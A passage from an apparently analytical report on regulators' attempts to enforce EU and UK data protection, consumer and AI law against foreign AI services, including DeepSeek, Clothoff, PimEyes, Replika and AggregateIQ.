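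DeepSeek's app was still in both Google's and Apple's stores on 11 August, according to a Euractiv report listed in Ground News' *Google keeps DeepSeek on German app store, spiting data protectors* (2025). In September, Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025) reported that Google had said it did not intend to remove the app and that Apple had not replied. By the end of the year, both companies had refused to remove it, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*.

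The authority planned to complain through the app stores' internal complaint systems, which the DSA requires, and could then turn to an out-of-court dispute body. That body cannot impose a binding solution either. No result appears to have become public by early December 2026.

A binding order would be stronger, but it is unclear whether a data protection authority could issue one to an app store in a case like this. Its powers cover whoever processes the data, and Apple and Google distribute the app but don't run the chatbot. In Britain, however, Ofcom can ask a court to order app stores to cut off a service.

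Some lawyers doubt that regulators should use notices this way. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asks whether Apple and Google should become "quasi-judicial arbiters" of GDPR disputes, and warns that an app could be treated as illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. The Berlin authority calls its method pragmatic, and the attempt was understandable, since its other options were to impose a fine it had little chance of collecting or to send another letter to China. The objection is also weaker because the stores did not remove the app.

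A small developer might fare worse than DeepSeek did. Removing a popular chatbot would annoy many of Google's customers, but Google would lose almost nothing by removing an obscure app. A two-person studio also may not have a lawyer to argue its case. App-store notices could therefore work best against the companies least able to contest a mistaken notice.

### Italy's case about false answers

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, objected instead that DeepSeek did not adequately warn users that its chatbot could invent facts, which AI developers call hallucination. The only warning in the chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. A fuller warning was in the terms of use, which users could reach only by scrolling to the bottom of the homepage.

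The AGCM opened its case on 2 April 2025. DeepSeek did not respond to the notice, so the authority published it in its weekly bulletin on 16 June. Greece and Italy had failed for years to deliver their papers to Clearview, and this case could have stalled in the same way. But in August DeepSeek asked to see the file. It hired lawyers in Milan, attended a hearing in September and offered commitments, which the AGCM made binding on 16 December.

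According to DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the document its lawyers filed, the company promised to:

- show a permanent warning in Italian under the chat box, telling users to check the accuracy of answers;
- add another warning to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance;
- translate its terms of use into Italian and show that version to visitors with Italian internet addresses;
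- train its staff in Italian consumer law and work on reducing hallucinations.

The first three promises are specific, cheap to keep and easy for anyone in Italy to check. The last is much vaguer. DeepSeek gave no current error rate and no target, and its lawyers said it already took several of the measures, such as filtering training data and searching the web for current information.

In return, the AGCM closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the promises and 120 days to report on them. If it breaks the promises, it faces a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million, and repeated breaches can lead to suspension of its business for up to 30 days. The AGCM would have the usual difficulty collecting a fine from China. The AGCM's press release *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*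 (30 April 2026) describes the permanent warnings as already in place.

The commitments are hard to reconcile with the company's reply to the Garante. A company that translates its terms for visitors from Italy can hardly claim that it has not entered the Italian market. If DeepSeek can recognise Italian internet addresses to choose a language, it could also use them to block access from Italy, so keeping the website open there is a choice. The two Italian authorities' actions also conflict. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, which would require the chatbot to stop serving them, while the other authority negotiated better warnings for the same people.

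A third Italian authority, the communications regulator AGCOM, enforces the DSA in Italy and considered the case its own. For that reason, in *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), it declined to give the AGCM the opinion it had asked for. AGCOM reasoned that DeepSeek's chatbot can search the web and combine the results, so it works like a search engine and falls under the DSA. The AGCM disagreed, pointing out that users have to switch on the search function and that the chatbot otherwise answers from what it learned in training.

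If AGCOM is right, the DSA would require DeepSeek to appoint a legal representative in the EU. Regulators can hold that representative liable for breaches of the Act, but generally cannot do the same with a GDPR representative. AGCOM reserved the right to take action. DeepSeek's only documented representative in these cases is the Korean one. The Garante found none for the EU in January 2025, and hiring Milan lawyers for one case does not count as appointing one.

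### Why restricting the app leaves the weights available

None of these measures applied to the weights of R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and resell them. A downloaded copy runs without contacting DeepSeek, so it would keep working even if every app store in Europe removed the app and every internet provider blocked the website. DeepSeek could delete the files it posted, but it cannot erase other people's copies.

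People can also change the model by training it further. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on Chinese politics that the original avoided. If a regulator negotiated a change to DeepSeek's own model, that would not affect Perplexity's version.

How much the availability of DeepSeek's open weights matters depends on the harm. Berlin's data protection commissioner objected to the app sending user data to China, and running the model locally can solve that problem. If a hospital in Munich runs it on its own servers, DeepSeek does not receive what the doctors type. Someone who wants to use a DeepSeek model lawfully in Germany may therefore do better with a local copy than with the official app.

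The Italian warnings are part of DeepSeek's website, so a company that builds its own chatbot on the weights has to add its own. The Garante's questions about training data are harder to deal with, because if a model has memorised someone's personal details, every copy can reproduce them, and an order to DeepSeek would not correct the copies already in circulation.

### What regulators can ask of European hosts

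Running the full-size R1 takes expensive server hardware, so most people who use it outside DeepSeek's service rely on another company to host it. If that company is in Europe, regulators can inspect its premises and collect fines from it.

Under the GDPR, a European business that offers a chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights needs a lawful reason to process users' messages. It must tell users what happens to their data, keep the data secure and delete it on request. A data protection authority can ask it to prove that no messages go to China. Consumer authorities can demand warnings about false answers, as the AGCM did in a case it closed alongside DeepSeek's. The company behind Nova AI, a service that gives users one interface to several chatbots, agreed to add such warnings and to explain which chatbots received users' questions. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models may add further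 duties.

Regulators can also ask hosts how DeepSeek trained the model. In an opinion of December 2024, the EDPB advised that a company using another developer's AI model should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer broke the GDPR in training it. A European host of DeepSeek's models would struggle to do this well, because DeepSeek did not give even the Garante a satisfactory account of its data. In principle, an authority could find the host's assessment inadequate and order it to stop using the model. The European firm would then suffer for DeepSeek's failure to explain its data, while DeepSeek would lose little, since it earns nothing from copies that others run.

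Websites where developers share model files are another possible target. Those with European offices must accept DSA notices, as Apple and Google do, but they could refuse to remove the files for the same reasons. Even if they complied, the files would still be available elsewhere. DeepSeek has also released smaller models that run on an ordinary laptop, and the GDPR does not apply to people who use one for purely personal purposes.

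Regulators face the original enforcement problem again when the host is outside Europe. Anyone can rent a server abroad, put a chatbot on it and offer it to Europeans, even anonymously. Open weights make this cheap because the operator does not need to develop a model. A regulator who succeeded completely against DeepSeek could still face many smaller services running the same model, and some of their operators might be as hard to find as the owner of Locatefamily.com.

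## Clothoff and PimEyes, AI services whose operators hide or move

DeepSeek disputed that EU law applied to it, but regulators knew which company they were writing to. The operators of two smaller AI services have been harder to identify or locate. Clothoff turns photographs of clothed people into fake nude images, and the people behind it have tried to stay anonymous. PimEyes uses a photograph of a face to find other pictures of the same person online. Its managing director is known, but it has claimed to be based in several countries.

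### Who runs Clothoff

Schoolchildren in Almendralejo, Spain, shared dozens of AI-generated nude images of local girls in a WhatsApp group, according to a Guardian investigation of Clothoff reprinted by Magzter as *Revealed*. The newspaper linked several names to the app and traced leads to Belarus and Russia.

Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) examined who hosted the websites. Some were on dedicated servers that held only a few sites, many of them related to deepfake pornography. Several of the websites' addresses had also been registered at around the same time. Bellingcat concluded that one entity was behind Clothoff and three similar services, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes. A shared server is good evidence of a business connection, but it does not identify the owner.

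According to *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show* (Belanger, 2025), a former Clothoff employee told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* in 2025 that the operators had bought a network of rival apps. The operators were also planning to expand worldwide. If this is right, a regulator that closed one of these sites might close only one brand of a larger business.

### Italy's order against Clothoff

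On 6 August 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent a formal request for information to AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company based in the British Virgin Islands, according to *Italy*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation. On 1 October, the Garante issued an urgent order that declared Clothoff's use of personal data unlawful and immediately restricted the company from processing Italian users' data, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025).

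According to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, the Garante found that Clothoff had no age restrictions, did not check whether the people in the photographs had consented, and did not tell viewers that AI had made the images. The authority could presumably establish most of this by looking at the website, without knowing anything about its owners. The missing consent check was the most serious failing, because a user who agrees to the site's terms cannot consent on behalf of a classmate whose photograph they upload.

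The order seems to have had little effect on Clothoff's business. In October 2025, the month it took effect, the main website had 1.98 million visits, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025, according to Indicator (2025), a publication that investigates digital deception. That figure is not broken down by country, so Italian visits could have fallen, but not by enough to stop the total from rising.

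In its July 2026 summary of the year's work, Garante Privacy (2026) still described its order as a provisional limitation, so the case had apparently not reached a final decision. A fine would have faced the same obstacles as the Garante's unpaid fine on Clearview, and the Clothoff company may also be little more than a name in an offshore register.

### Fines, lawsuits and seizures

Other authorities have pursued similar services on different grounds. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, the operator of an undressing site, £50,000 for not having age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer an information request. The age-check duty is meant to keep children from pornographic material, so a site could satisfy it with strict checks and still make fake nudes for adults without the consent of the people shown.

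San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, has had more success closing sites. In August 2024 he sued the operators of 16 undressing websites, which had attracted 200 million visits in six months, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. His office did not know who all the operators were at first. It traced some of them by contacting companies that provided the sites with search or payment services, and named more of the defendants in an amended complaint in March 2025.

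The San Francisco City Attorney's Office (2025) reported that by 2 June 2025, ten of the most-visited sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. Some domain registrars, which sell website addresses, and registries, which keep the master lists of those addresses, had cooperated. One defendant, the company Briver, had accepted a permanent injunction.

*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports an update Chiu gave in February 2026. Eleven sites had shut down and a second defendant had settled. He expected default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant does not respond, against Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs. His office was still trying to deliver court papers to another defendant.

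Chiu said the sites had shut "at least in California", so some may still serve users elsewhere. If so, the result resembles the geo-blocking that Ofcom obtained from some of the providers it fined. It protects people in California from new images made by users there, but not from images made by users in other countries.

Two of the three companies facing default judgments may be within European regulators' reach. The caption of the San Francisco City Attorney's complaint, *People of the State of California vs. Sol Ecom, Inc*, gives their full names as Defirex OÜ and CodeBionic Labs OÜ. "OÜ" is the Estonian abbreviation for a private limited company, so both appear to be registered in the EU. Estonia lets foreigners set up companies online, so the owners and their money may be elsewhere. But an Estonian regulator would have a company register to consult and a legal address to write to, which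 is more than the Garante had with Clothoff.

Clothoff was among the services Chiu sued, but the British Virgin Islands company is not a named defendant. According to Belanger, the former employee said the operators seemed "unimpressed by the lawsuit". Clothoff's visits more than doubled after the case had run for a year, which supports this account.

A default judgment can still be useful when the owner never appears. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, told Fortune (2024) that the city could use one to obtain orders affecting registrars, web hosts and payment processors. Unlike a European fine, those orders could shut down a site without its owner's participation.

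Private companies have also sued. In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued the Hong Kong company Joy Timeline there to stop it from advertising its CrushAI undressing apps on Meta's platforms. Any effect on other advertisers was limited. Meta ran at least 9,156 adverts for 11 undressing tools between 10 September and late 2025, and Indicator counted more than 25,000 over the year. Unlike most regulators, Meta could reject the adverts itself, without going to court.

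American prosecutors have also seized sites that publish fake sexual images. The US Justice Department took over several domains in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced in September that 12 more sites had been seized, which had used the likenesses of 1,200 people. Seizing a publisher's domain immediately makes its images harder to find, but a service like Clothoff makes images without keeping a public collection, and its users have already downloaded what they made.

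### Pressure on the companies that serve the sites

An undressing site needs a web address, servers, a way to take payments and a way to attract customers, and it usually gets these from other companies. Lakatos and Mantzarlis examined which companies 85 such sites relied on. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery (serving copies of a site from many locations to speed it up) to 62 of them. Users could sign in to 53 of the 85 with a Google account. Some sites accepted card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary.

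These suppliers have offices, lawyers and rules about what customers may do. A regulator, prosecutor or journalist can tell a supplier what one of its customers is selling, and the supplier can then end the contract without anyone having to find the customer. Payment companies can also help identify an operator, because they generally have to know whom they are paying.

Some suppliers matter more to a site than others, and hosting can be critical. Mr. Deepfakes, a large site for fake pornographic videos, closed for good in May 2025 after what it called "a critical service provider" ended its service and it lost data, 404 Media reported. Nobody outside the site knew which provider it was or why it had left. The site had built a large collection of videos and forum posts that its owner could not easily recreate. An undressing service has less to lose, because its product is software that produces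 new images on request.

Payment companies have influenced businesses that want to stay respectable. Civitai, an AI model-sharing site backed by a well-known American investor, banned models made to imitate real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. But Civitai had plenty of lawful content to protect. An undressing site would have to give up its whole business to make the same concession, so it has a strong reason to look for another way to get paid.

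Sign-in services and advertising networks probably have less influence. A site that lost Google's log-in button would be less convenient but could keep running. Adverts on Facebook and Instagram bring in new customers, but according to Indicator, the most popular services rely more on referrals from adult websites and content creators, and seem to have steady repeat customers. Removing the adverts would still be worthwhile, since they show these tools to people, including teenagers, who were not looking for them.

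Outsiders usually see only that a site has stayed online, so they can't easily tell how quickly its operator replaces a supplier. Traffic gives an indirect measure. In October 2025 ten of the leading undressing sites together had more than 10 million visits, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator. San Francisco had announced the closure of ten sites during those six months. Within months, the trade as a whole had made up for any traffic it lost to the closures, either because the remaining sites gained customers or because operators moved to other brands. These figures do not show whether traffic would have grown faster without the closures.

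Most of the suppliers on the list are American, which helps to explain why a city attorney in San Francisco could get sites closed while the Garante could not. European regulators would have to work through those suppliers' European subsidiaries. They may have stronger powers over hosting companies than Berlin's authority had over Apple and Google, because the GDPR lets authorities give orders to processors, meaning companies that handle personal data on someone else's behalf. A company that stores uploaded photographs for an undressing site is probably a processor. The authority would still have to identify that company, which would need to be within its reach.

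Pressure on suppliers can also hurt lawful businesses, because a payment company can drop a customer without hearing the customer's side, and cautious companies may drop lawful adult sites along with unlawful ones. That is a reason to prefer a court order, or at least a clear rule about which services are illegal. Undressing services are an easier case than most because it is hard to think of a legitimate reason to make a realistic nude picture of someone without their consent.

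### The AI Act's ban on non-consensual sexual images

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 to add such a rule. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and carries the Act's highest penalties, according to the legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery (2026).

The new rule concerns AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel rule covers child sexual abuse material. Providers may not put a system on the EU market in either of two situations:

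- Producing such material is what the system is for.
- Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, which users can get without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse.

The second situation matters to developers of general image generators, who can comply by filtering requests and results. Clothoff would fall under the first. According to the preamble to the amendment, a service intended for nude images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. The Garante found that Clothoff did not check consent at all, which would weaken any claim that its users have permission from the people they undress.

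The rule also forbids deployers from using any AI system to make such material. It does not cover cartoons, pictures of people who do not exist, or edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. It does not forbid developers from building a model that can produce nude images.

The ban does not cover many of Clothoff's customers, because the AI Act exempts purely personal use. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home does not break the Act, though they may well commit a crime under national law.

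Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse, concluded that existing law already gave enough grounds for acting against online sexual violence. The Dutch justice minister had also identified many criminal offences that prosecutors could use against providers of undressing apps. On this view, the authorities needed to enforce the laws they had. The Garante, for example, had already found Clothoff in breach of the GDPR 14 months before the new ban applied.

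The ban does make some cases easier to prove. Chiu told Mantzarlis that victims had found almost no legal remedy, partly because it is nearly impossible to determine which website made a particular image. Under the new rule, an authority can use what a service offers to show that its purpose is making such pictures, without linking the website to a particular picture or victim.

A clear ban should also strengthen notices to European platforms under the Digital Services Act. Platforms should find a notice about an advert for an undressing service much easier to judge than Berlin's notices about DeepSeek, because they can check the advert against a specific prohibition. The ban also covers systems released under open-source licences (consolidated text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026), so sites that share undressing models could receive similar notices.

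But the ban applies to whoever puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. A company that only processes the operator's payments does none of these, so the ban does not directly require it to do anything. The company may still drop the operator to avoid involvement in an unlawful business.

The penalties are also poorly suited to small operators nobody can identify. The maximum fine for breaking one of the Act's prohibitions is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts. An operator with €1 million in annual revenue could be fined at most €70,000, which may be less than the profit from ignoring the rule. An authority also has to identify the operator before it can impose any fine.

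### PimEyes and its changing addresses

PimEyes has been more open than Clothoff about its ownership. Two Polish programmers created it in 2017, and a Georgian academic told *The New York Times* in 2022 that he had bought it in December 2021. Its location is less clear. During a complaint that began in July 2020, PimEyes claimed to be based in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize, and it now appears to be in Dubai, according to *No action taken against PimEyes* by noyb, an Austrian privacy group that supports the complainant.

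PimEyes works much like Clearview, except that anyone can use it. Paying customers get more details, such as how likely a match is to be correct. Critics mainly fear that a stalker could photograph a stranger in the street and identify them.

Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority (LfDI) opened proceedings against PimEyes on 26 May 2021. In the authority's press release, *Gesichtserkennung* (2021), then-commissioner Stefan Brink warned that people could lose their anonymity. More than five years later, the authority has apparently not announced an outcome.

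The July 2020 complaint went to Hamburg's authority, and the case shows how a company's uncertain address can slow proceedings. The Polish authority could have led the case if the company had an establishment in Poland, but without one, Hamburg had to deal with the company itself. According to noyb's timeline, Hamburg said in November 2022 that it needed more information, and in October 2023 noyb sent it entries from the Polish company register and the address that PimEyes and other companies had used.

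The Hamburg authority closed the case in November 2025 because it thought it might not be able to enforce any measures, according to *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026), an article by a member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The authority accepted that PimEyes had acted unlawfully and should have answered the complainant's request for access and deletion. But PimEyes appeared to be in Dubai and did not respond to enquiries, so the authority only sent it an "information letter". noyb says the authority apparently never checked whether the addresses on the website were accurate.

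The complainant, Matthias Marx, a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, sued the Hamburg authority on 30 April 2026. The court had apparently not ruled by early December. If he wins, the authority would have to reconsider his complaint and probably take effective measures.

Hamburg can argue that it has limited staff and that an order PimEyes ignores would help nobody. Clearview's unpaid fines support this argument. But Hamburg had options besides a large fine or a letter. noyb suggests freezing PimEyes's money in Europe, ordering its service providers to delete data, and acting directly against the company's Georgian managing director.

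The first two are more promising because they do not depend on where PimEyes says it is. PimEyes charges for access to its search results, so money from European customers passes through payment companies, some of which may hold it in Europe for a time. If a European company hosts any of the face data, Hamburg or another authority could issue an order to that company as a processor. In both cases the authority would have to find out who the suppliers are, and noyb does not name any. Acting against the managing director would face the same difficulty as the Dutch plan to penalise Clearview's directors, unless he has property in the EU or travels there.

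A formal decision might also have an effect without being enforced, because it would give payment companies and hosts a reason to reconsider their contracts. An unpublished letter to PimEyes does not do this. Pressure on suppliers would matter more with PimEyes than with Clearview, because PimEyes sells to the public and an authority cannot warn every customer individually.

PimEyes may also be breaking the AI Act. The Act's *Chapter II* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras. The ban has applied since February 2025 and appears to cover what PimEyes does. As with Clothoff, a clearer prohibition could help an authority persuade a European supplier to stop working with the company. It would not settle which country PimEyes is in or make the company reply to letters.

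## Replika and AggregateIQ, small foreign companies that answered the regulator

PimEyes did not reply to Hamburg's enquiries, but some small foreign companies do answer European regulators. Luka Inc., the San Francisco startup that makes the chatbot Replika, sent Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, six letters between March and July 2023. Users can set up Replika as a virtual friend, therapist, mentor or romantic partner. AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that ran online advertising for political campaigns, told the ICO, the British data protection authority, that it was outside the regulator's jurisdiction, but agreed to cooperate a month later.

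### Italy's order against Replika

On 2 February 2023 the Garante issued an urgent order that temporarily barred Luka from processing the data of people in Italy. It had found that anyone could open an account with a name, an email address and a gender, and that the chatbot did not block users who said they were children. Reviewers in the main app stores had complained of sexually inappropriate replies.

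The Garante also objected to Luka's legal basis, the ground on which the GDPR allows a company to use someone's data. Luka relied on its contract with users, but minors cannot make binding contracts under Italian law, as IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* explains.

Luka blocked access to the app and website from Italy, then tried to get the order lifted. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that later imposed a fine, summarizes the correspondence in detail. Luka asked the Garante to lift the order in March and again in April, attended a hearing on 31 May, and offered to end all sexual conversations for users in Italy.

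On 22 June the Garante suspended its order on six conditions. Luka had to meet four of them by 28 July:

- show Italian users an updated privacy policy before they registered;
- put an age check on every registration page;
- add a "cooling-off period", so that a child who failed the check could not immediately try again with a different birth date;
- give users a simple way to exercise their rights, such as having their data deleted.

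The other two requirements were that Luka submit, 15 days before it reopened in Italy, plans for keeping under-18s out and for letting users report inappropriate replies. On 14 July Luka told the Garante that it had met all six.

It is unclear when Italians got Replika back. Luka still described the reopening as a future event in that July letter, and the Garante gives no date for it. Garante staff later registered accounts while testing the age check, which suggests that the service was open in Italy by April 2025, unless they connected from abroad. IAPP's headline refers to a "reaffirmed" ban, but the published parts of the 2025 decision contain an order to fix specific defects and no new ban.

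OpenAI, a much larger company, dealt with the same regulator faster. It took ChatGPT offline in Italy in March 2023 and restored it by 28 April, after it "addressed or clarified" the Garante's concerns, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). Luka waited nearly five months for permission to reopen. OpenAI may have been faster because it could put more lawyers and engineers on the problem, though the Garante may also have thought a companion chatbot posed greater risks to children.

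### The €5 million fine

The Garante sent Luka formal charges on 27 February 2024, and this time Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. The charges concerned how the service worked on 2 February 2023, so Luka could not clear itself by pointing to later improvements. On 19 May 2025 the Garante announced a €5 million fine in its press release *AI* and opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model. Luka did not immediately comment, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2025).

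Before fining Luka, the Garante checked whether the company's changes worked:

| Measure | What Luka reported in 2023 | What the Garante found by April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age check | On every registration page, for adults only | Users could change their birth date afterwards, even to one that made them a minor, and keep their access |
| Cooling-off period | 24 hours, enforced through account details and a cookie | Did not work in a private browser window if the user entered a new email address, even a fake one |
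| Language analysis | Users who identified themselves as minors had to confirm their age | Worked only when a user stated unmistakably that they were under 18 |
| Reporting replies | Users could mark replies as inappropriate | Users could do so, but the effect was impossible to see |
| Privacy policy | Updated | Gave a legal basis for each use of data, but was only in English, did not say how long Luka kept data and could mislead users about transfers to the United States |

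The Garante accepted that the new privacy policy had fixed the problem with the legal basis. It gave Luka 30 days to correct the remaining defects in the policy and the age check, and 60 days to report what it had done.

According to a note on the decision, an appeal was pending, and no outcome has become public. There is no public record of Luka paying the fine, and it probably has not paid while contesting it. Because of the appeal, the Garante did not impose the additional penalty of publishing the full order, which is probably why the public version omits the passages on the fine. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether cooperation reduced it.

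The Garante fined Luka even though it cooperated, whereas Ofcom generally does not fine companies that comply. Luka's answers also helped the Garante prove that the GDPR applied. The Garante cited Luka's letter reporting that it had blocked people in Italy as evidence that Replika had been offered to them. DeepSeek, by contrast, told the same regulator that it had never entered the Italian market. A lawyer advising a small foreign company could reasonably worry that a helpful first reply will be used as evidence against it.

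Luka disputed the Garante's authority in May 2023 by claiming that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, where employees helped make decisions about its language models. If that had been true, the Dutch authority would have led the case under the GDPR's one-stop shop. The Garante rejected the claim because Luka had not named the Dutch company or supplied any documents, and because Luka's terms of service described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The claim was also risky for Luka, since a real Dutch office would have given European authorities something to seize.

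### Which changes reached users outside Italy

Some of Luka's changes affected users elsewhere before they affected any Italians. On 31 March 2023, while Replika was still blocked in Italy, Luka reported that it had put an age check on all its registration pages and limited sexual conversations to people who were already users on 1 February 2023, the day before the Garante's order. The Italian case therefore removed a feature for new users in other countries. Luka listed both changes among its responses to the order, although only its letters describe how widely they applied.

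Luka proposed stricter rules for Italy alone. Italian users would have a free version and a paid version with romantic but not sexual content, and the payment card would serve as a further age check. Existing customers in other countries could apparently continue their sexual conversations.

Luka's revised privacy policy applied to everyone, but by April 2025 the company had not translated it into Italian. A translation would have cost little and helped only Italian users. Apart from the temporary geo-block, Luka seems to have been more willing to change the product it sold everywhere than to maintain anything specific to Italy.

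### The British notice to AggregateIQ

AggregateIQ, based in Victoria, British Columbia, worked for several pro-Brexit campaigns in the 2016 referendum, including Vote Leave. The Canadian lawyer Wendy Wagner describes it as a small campaign service provider, but it paid for about $2 million of Facebook advertising for Vote Leave. The ICO investigated the firm as part of a wider inquiry into political data that also covered Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used data harvested from Facebook.

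AggregateIQ at first refused to cooperate. Its letter of 5 March 2018 said that it was "not subject to the jurisdiction of the ICO" and considered its involvement closed, according to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018). The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, then told the Canadian Parliament that the firm was not answering her questions properly, but from April it cooperated fully.

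The ICO found that AggregateIQ still held 397 names and email addresses from the UK. The firm had accidentally left them open to the public on GitLab, a site where programmers store code, and had backed them up to its own server in 2017. It said it had failed to delete the backup, contrary to its usual practice.

On 6 July 2018, six weeks after the GDPR took effect, the ICO gave AggregateIQ 30 days to stop processing personal data of UK or EU citizens for data analytics, political campaigning or any other advertising purpose. National Magazine's *AggregateIQ first Canadian company to get notice* calls the order the ICO's first extraterritorial enforcement notice under the GDPR.

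Read literally, the order covered far more than 397 addresses and would have stopped AggregateIQ from using any EU citizen's data for advertising. The firm appealed, arguing partly that the notice did not make clear what it had to do. It also pointed out that Canadian officials had ordered it to preserve the data. SecurityWeek's *UK Regulator Issues Second GDPR Enforcement Notice on Canadian Firm* rightly objects that the firm could have kept the data for Canadian investigators without using it for advertising. But deleting the data would have broken the Canadian order.

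The ICO replaced the notice on 24 October 2018. The new version dropped the broad ban on advertising and required AggregateIQ to erase the UK data it had already told the ICO about. The 30-day deadline for erasure would begin only when British Columbia's privacy commissioner closed its investigation or agreed to the deletion. AggregateIQ accepted these terms and withdrew its appeal.

The revised notice was narrower but not perfectly clear. It identified people in the UK by their email domain, and David Flint, a lawyer quoted by SecurityWeek, asked what would happen to British people with outlook.com addresses. So few addresses were involved that any gap was probably small.

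AggregateIQ withdrew its appeal, so no tribunal decided whether the GDPR applied to it. Mishcon de Reya's *First UK enforcement action under GDPR and the new Data Protection Act* (2018), a law firm's commentary, notes that the ICO relied on the GDPR's test for monitoring people's behaviour. AggregateIQ could have argued that it finished its referendum work two years before the GDPR applied, and that storing a forgotten backup is not monitoring. Because it gave up this plausible defence, the case is better evidence of voluntary compliance than of the law's reach.

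### The Canadian investigation

The British Columbia and federal privacy commissioners announced a joint investigation of AggregateIQ on 5 April 2018, partly in response to Denham's concerns. They interviewed the firm's principals under oath, visited its office and searched its devices, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of AggregateIQ Data Services Ltd* (2019). The ICO could not do these things in Victoria. The British and Canadian regulators also exchanged information, according to the ICO's *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update*.

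The Canadian regulators applied their own law to what AggregateIQ did in Canada, even when the data concerned voters in other countries, so they did not have to decide how far the GDPR reaches. They found that AggregateIQ had given Facebook the names and email addresses of Vote Leave supporters to target advertising at them and to find similar people. Vote Leave's privacy notice had not told supporters that this would happen, so their consent was inadequate under Canadian law. This was a stronger finding for British voters than the ICO's, which, under British law, was that there was no evidence of unlawful processing beyond the data covered by its notice.

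The commissioners also found that poor security had put the personal information of about 35 million people at risk. They recommended better checks on consent, better security and the deletion of data that AggregateIQ no longer needed. The firm agreed to the recommendations, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2019) planned to check on its progress. Lawson Lundell's *AggregateIQ Breached Privacy Laws; No Fines But Lots of Work to Comply* notes that there was no fine. The changes apply to the firm's work generally, so campaigns and voters outside Britain should benefit too.

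AggregateIQ deleted the British data only after the Canadian investigation had ended. In a letter to a parliamentary committee on 2 October 2020, more than two years after the original notice, the ICO (2020) reported that it had received confirmation of the deletion. The Canadian regulators' involvement probably made AggregateIQ more willing to comply, but their preservation order delayed the deletion.

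### Why they answered

The companies' actions are documented, but their motives mostly have to be inferred. Luka's repeated requests to lift the order suggest that it wanted its Italian users back. But Luka told the Garante that only a minimal proportion of its users were in Italy, so the Italian market alone seems a weak reason to change the service elsewhere. Luka may have worried more that other European regulators would copy the Garante, which would also explain why it claimed to have a Dutch office and to qualify for the one-stop shop as a result.

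Luka may also have made the changes to protect its product's reputation. It markets Replika as good for emotional wellbeing, and reports of a chatbot making sexual remarks to children threaten that claim in any country. The changes were also fairly cheap, since they mostly involved registration pages, content settings and a privacy policy. The Garante's account gives no sign that an American regulator put pressure on Luka. The company stopped answering once the Garante had suspended its order and moved on to punishment, when a reply could no longer win back users.

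Pressure at home is the best-supported explanation for AggregateIQ's cooperation with the ICO, which began the month the Canadian regulators announced their joint investigation. The timing does not prove the cause, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal was also in the news and politicians in both countries were questioning the firm. But after April 2018 it had to answer to regulators in its own province anyway, so refusing to cooperate with the British one would have gained it little.

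Complying with the revised notice was also easy, since it only required AggregateIQ to delete a small, forgotten file. The company had contested the original notice, which threatened its advertising business. Concern for its reputation probably influenced its decision to comply, since political campaigns do not want a supplier that attracts investigations, but there is no public evidence that any client asked it to cooperate.

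A British company in the same investigation behaved worse. SCL Elections, which traded as Cambridge Analytica, failed to comply with an ICO notice about an American academic's request for his data. The ICO prosecuted it, and the penalty was £18,000. SCL had also planned to move its data offshore to escape the ICO's scrutiny, but collapsed before it could do so. The ICO could prosecute SCL because it was in Britain, but by then the company was insolvent and, unlike AggregateIQ, which was beyond the ICO's reach but still had clients, had no future business to protect.

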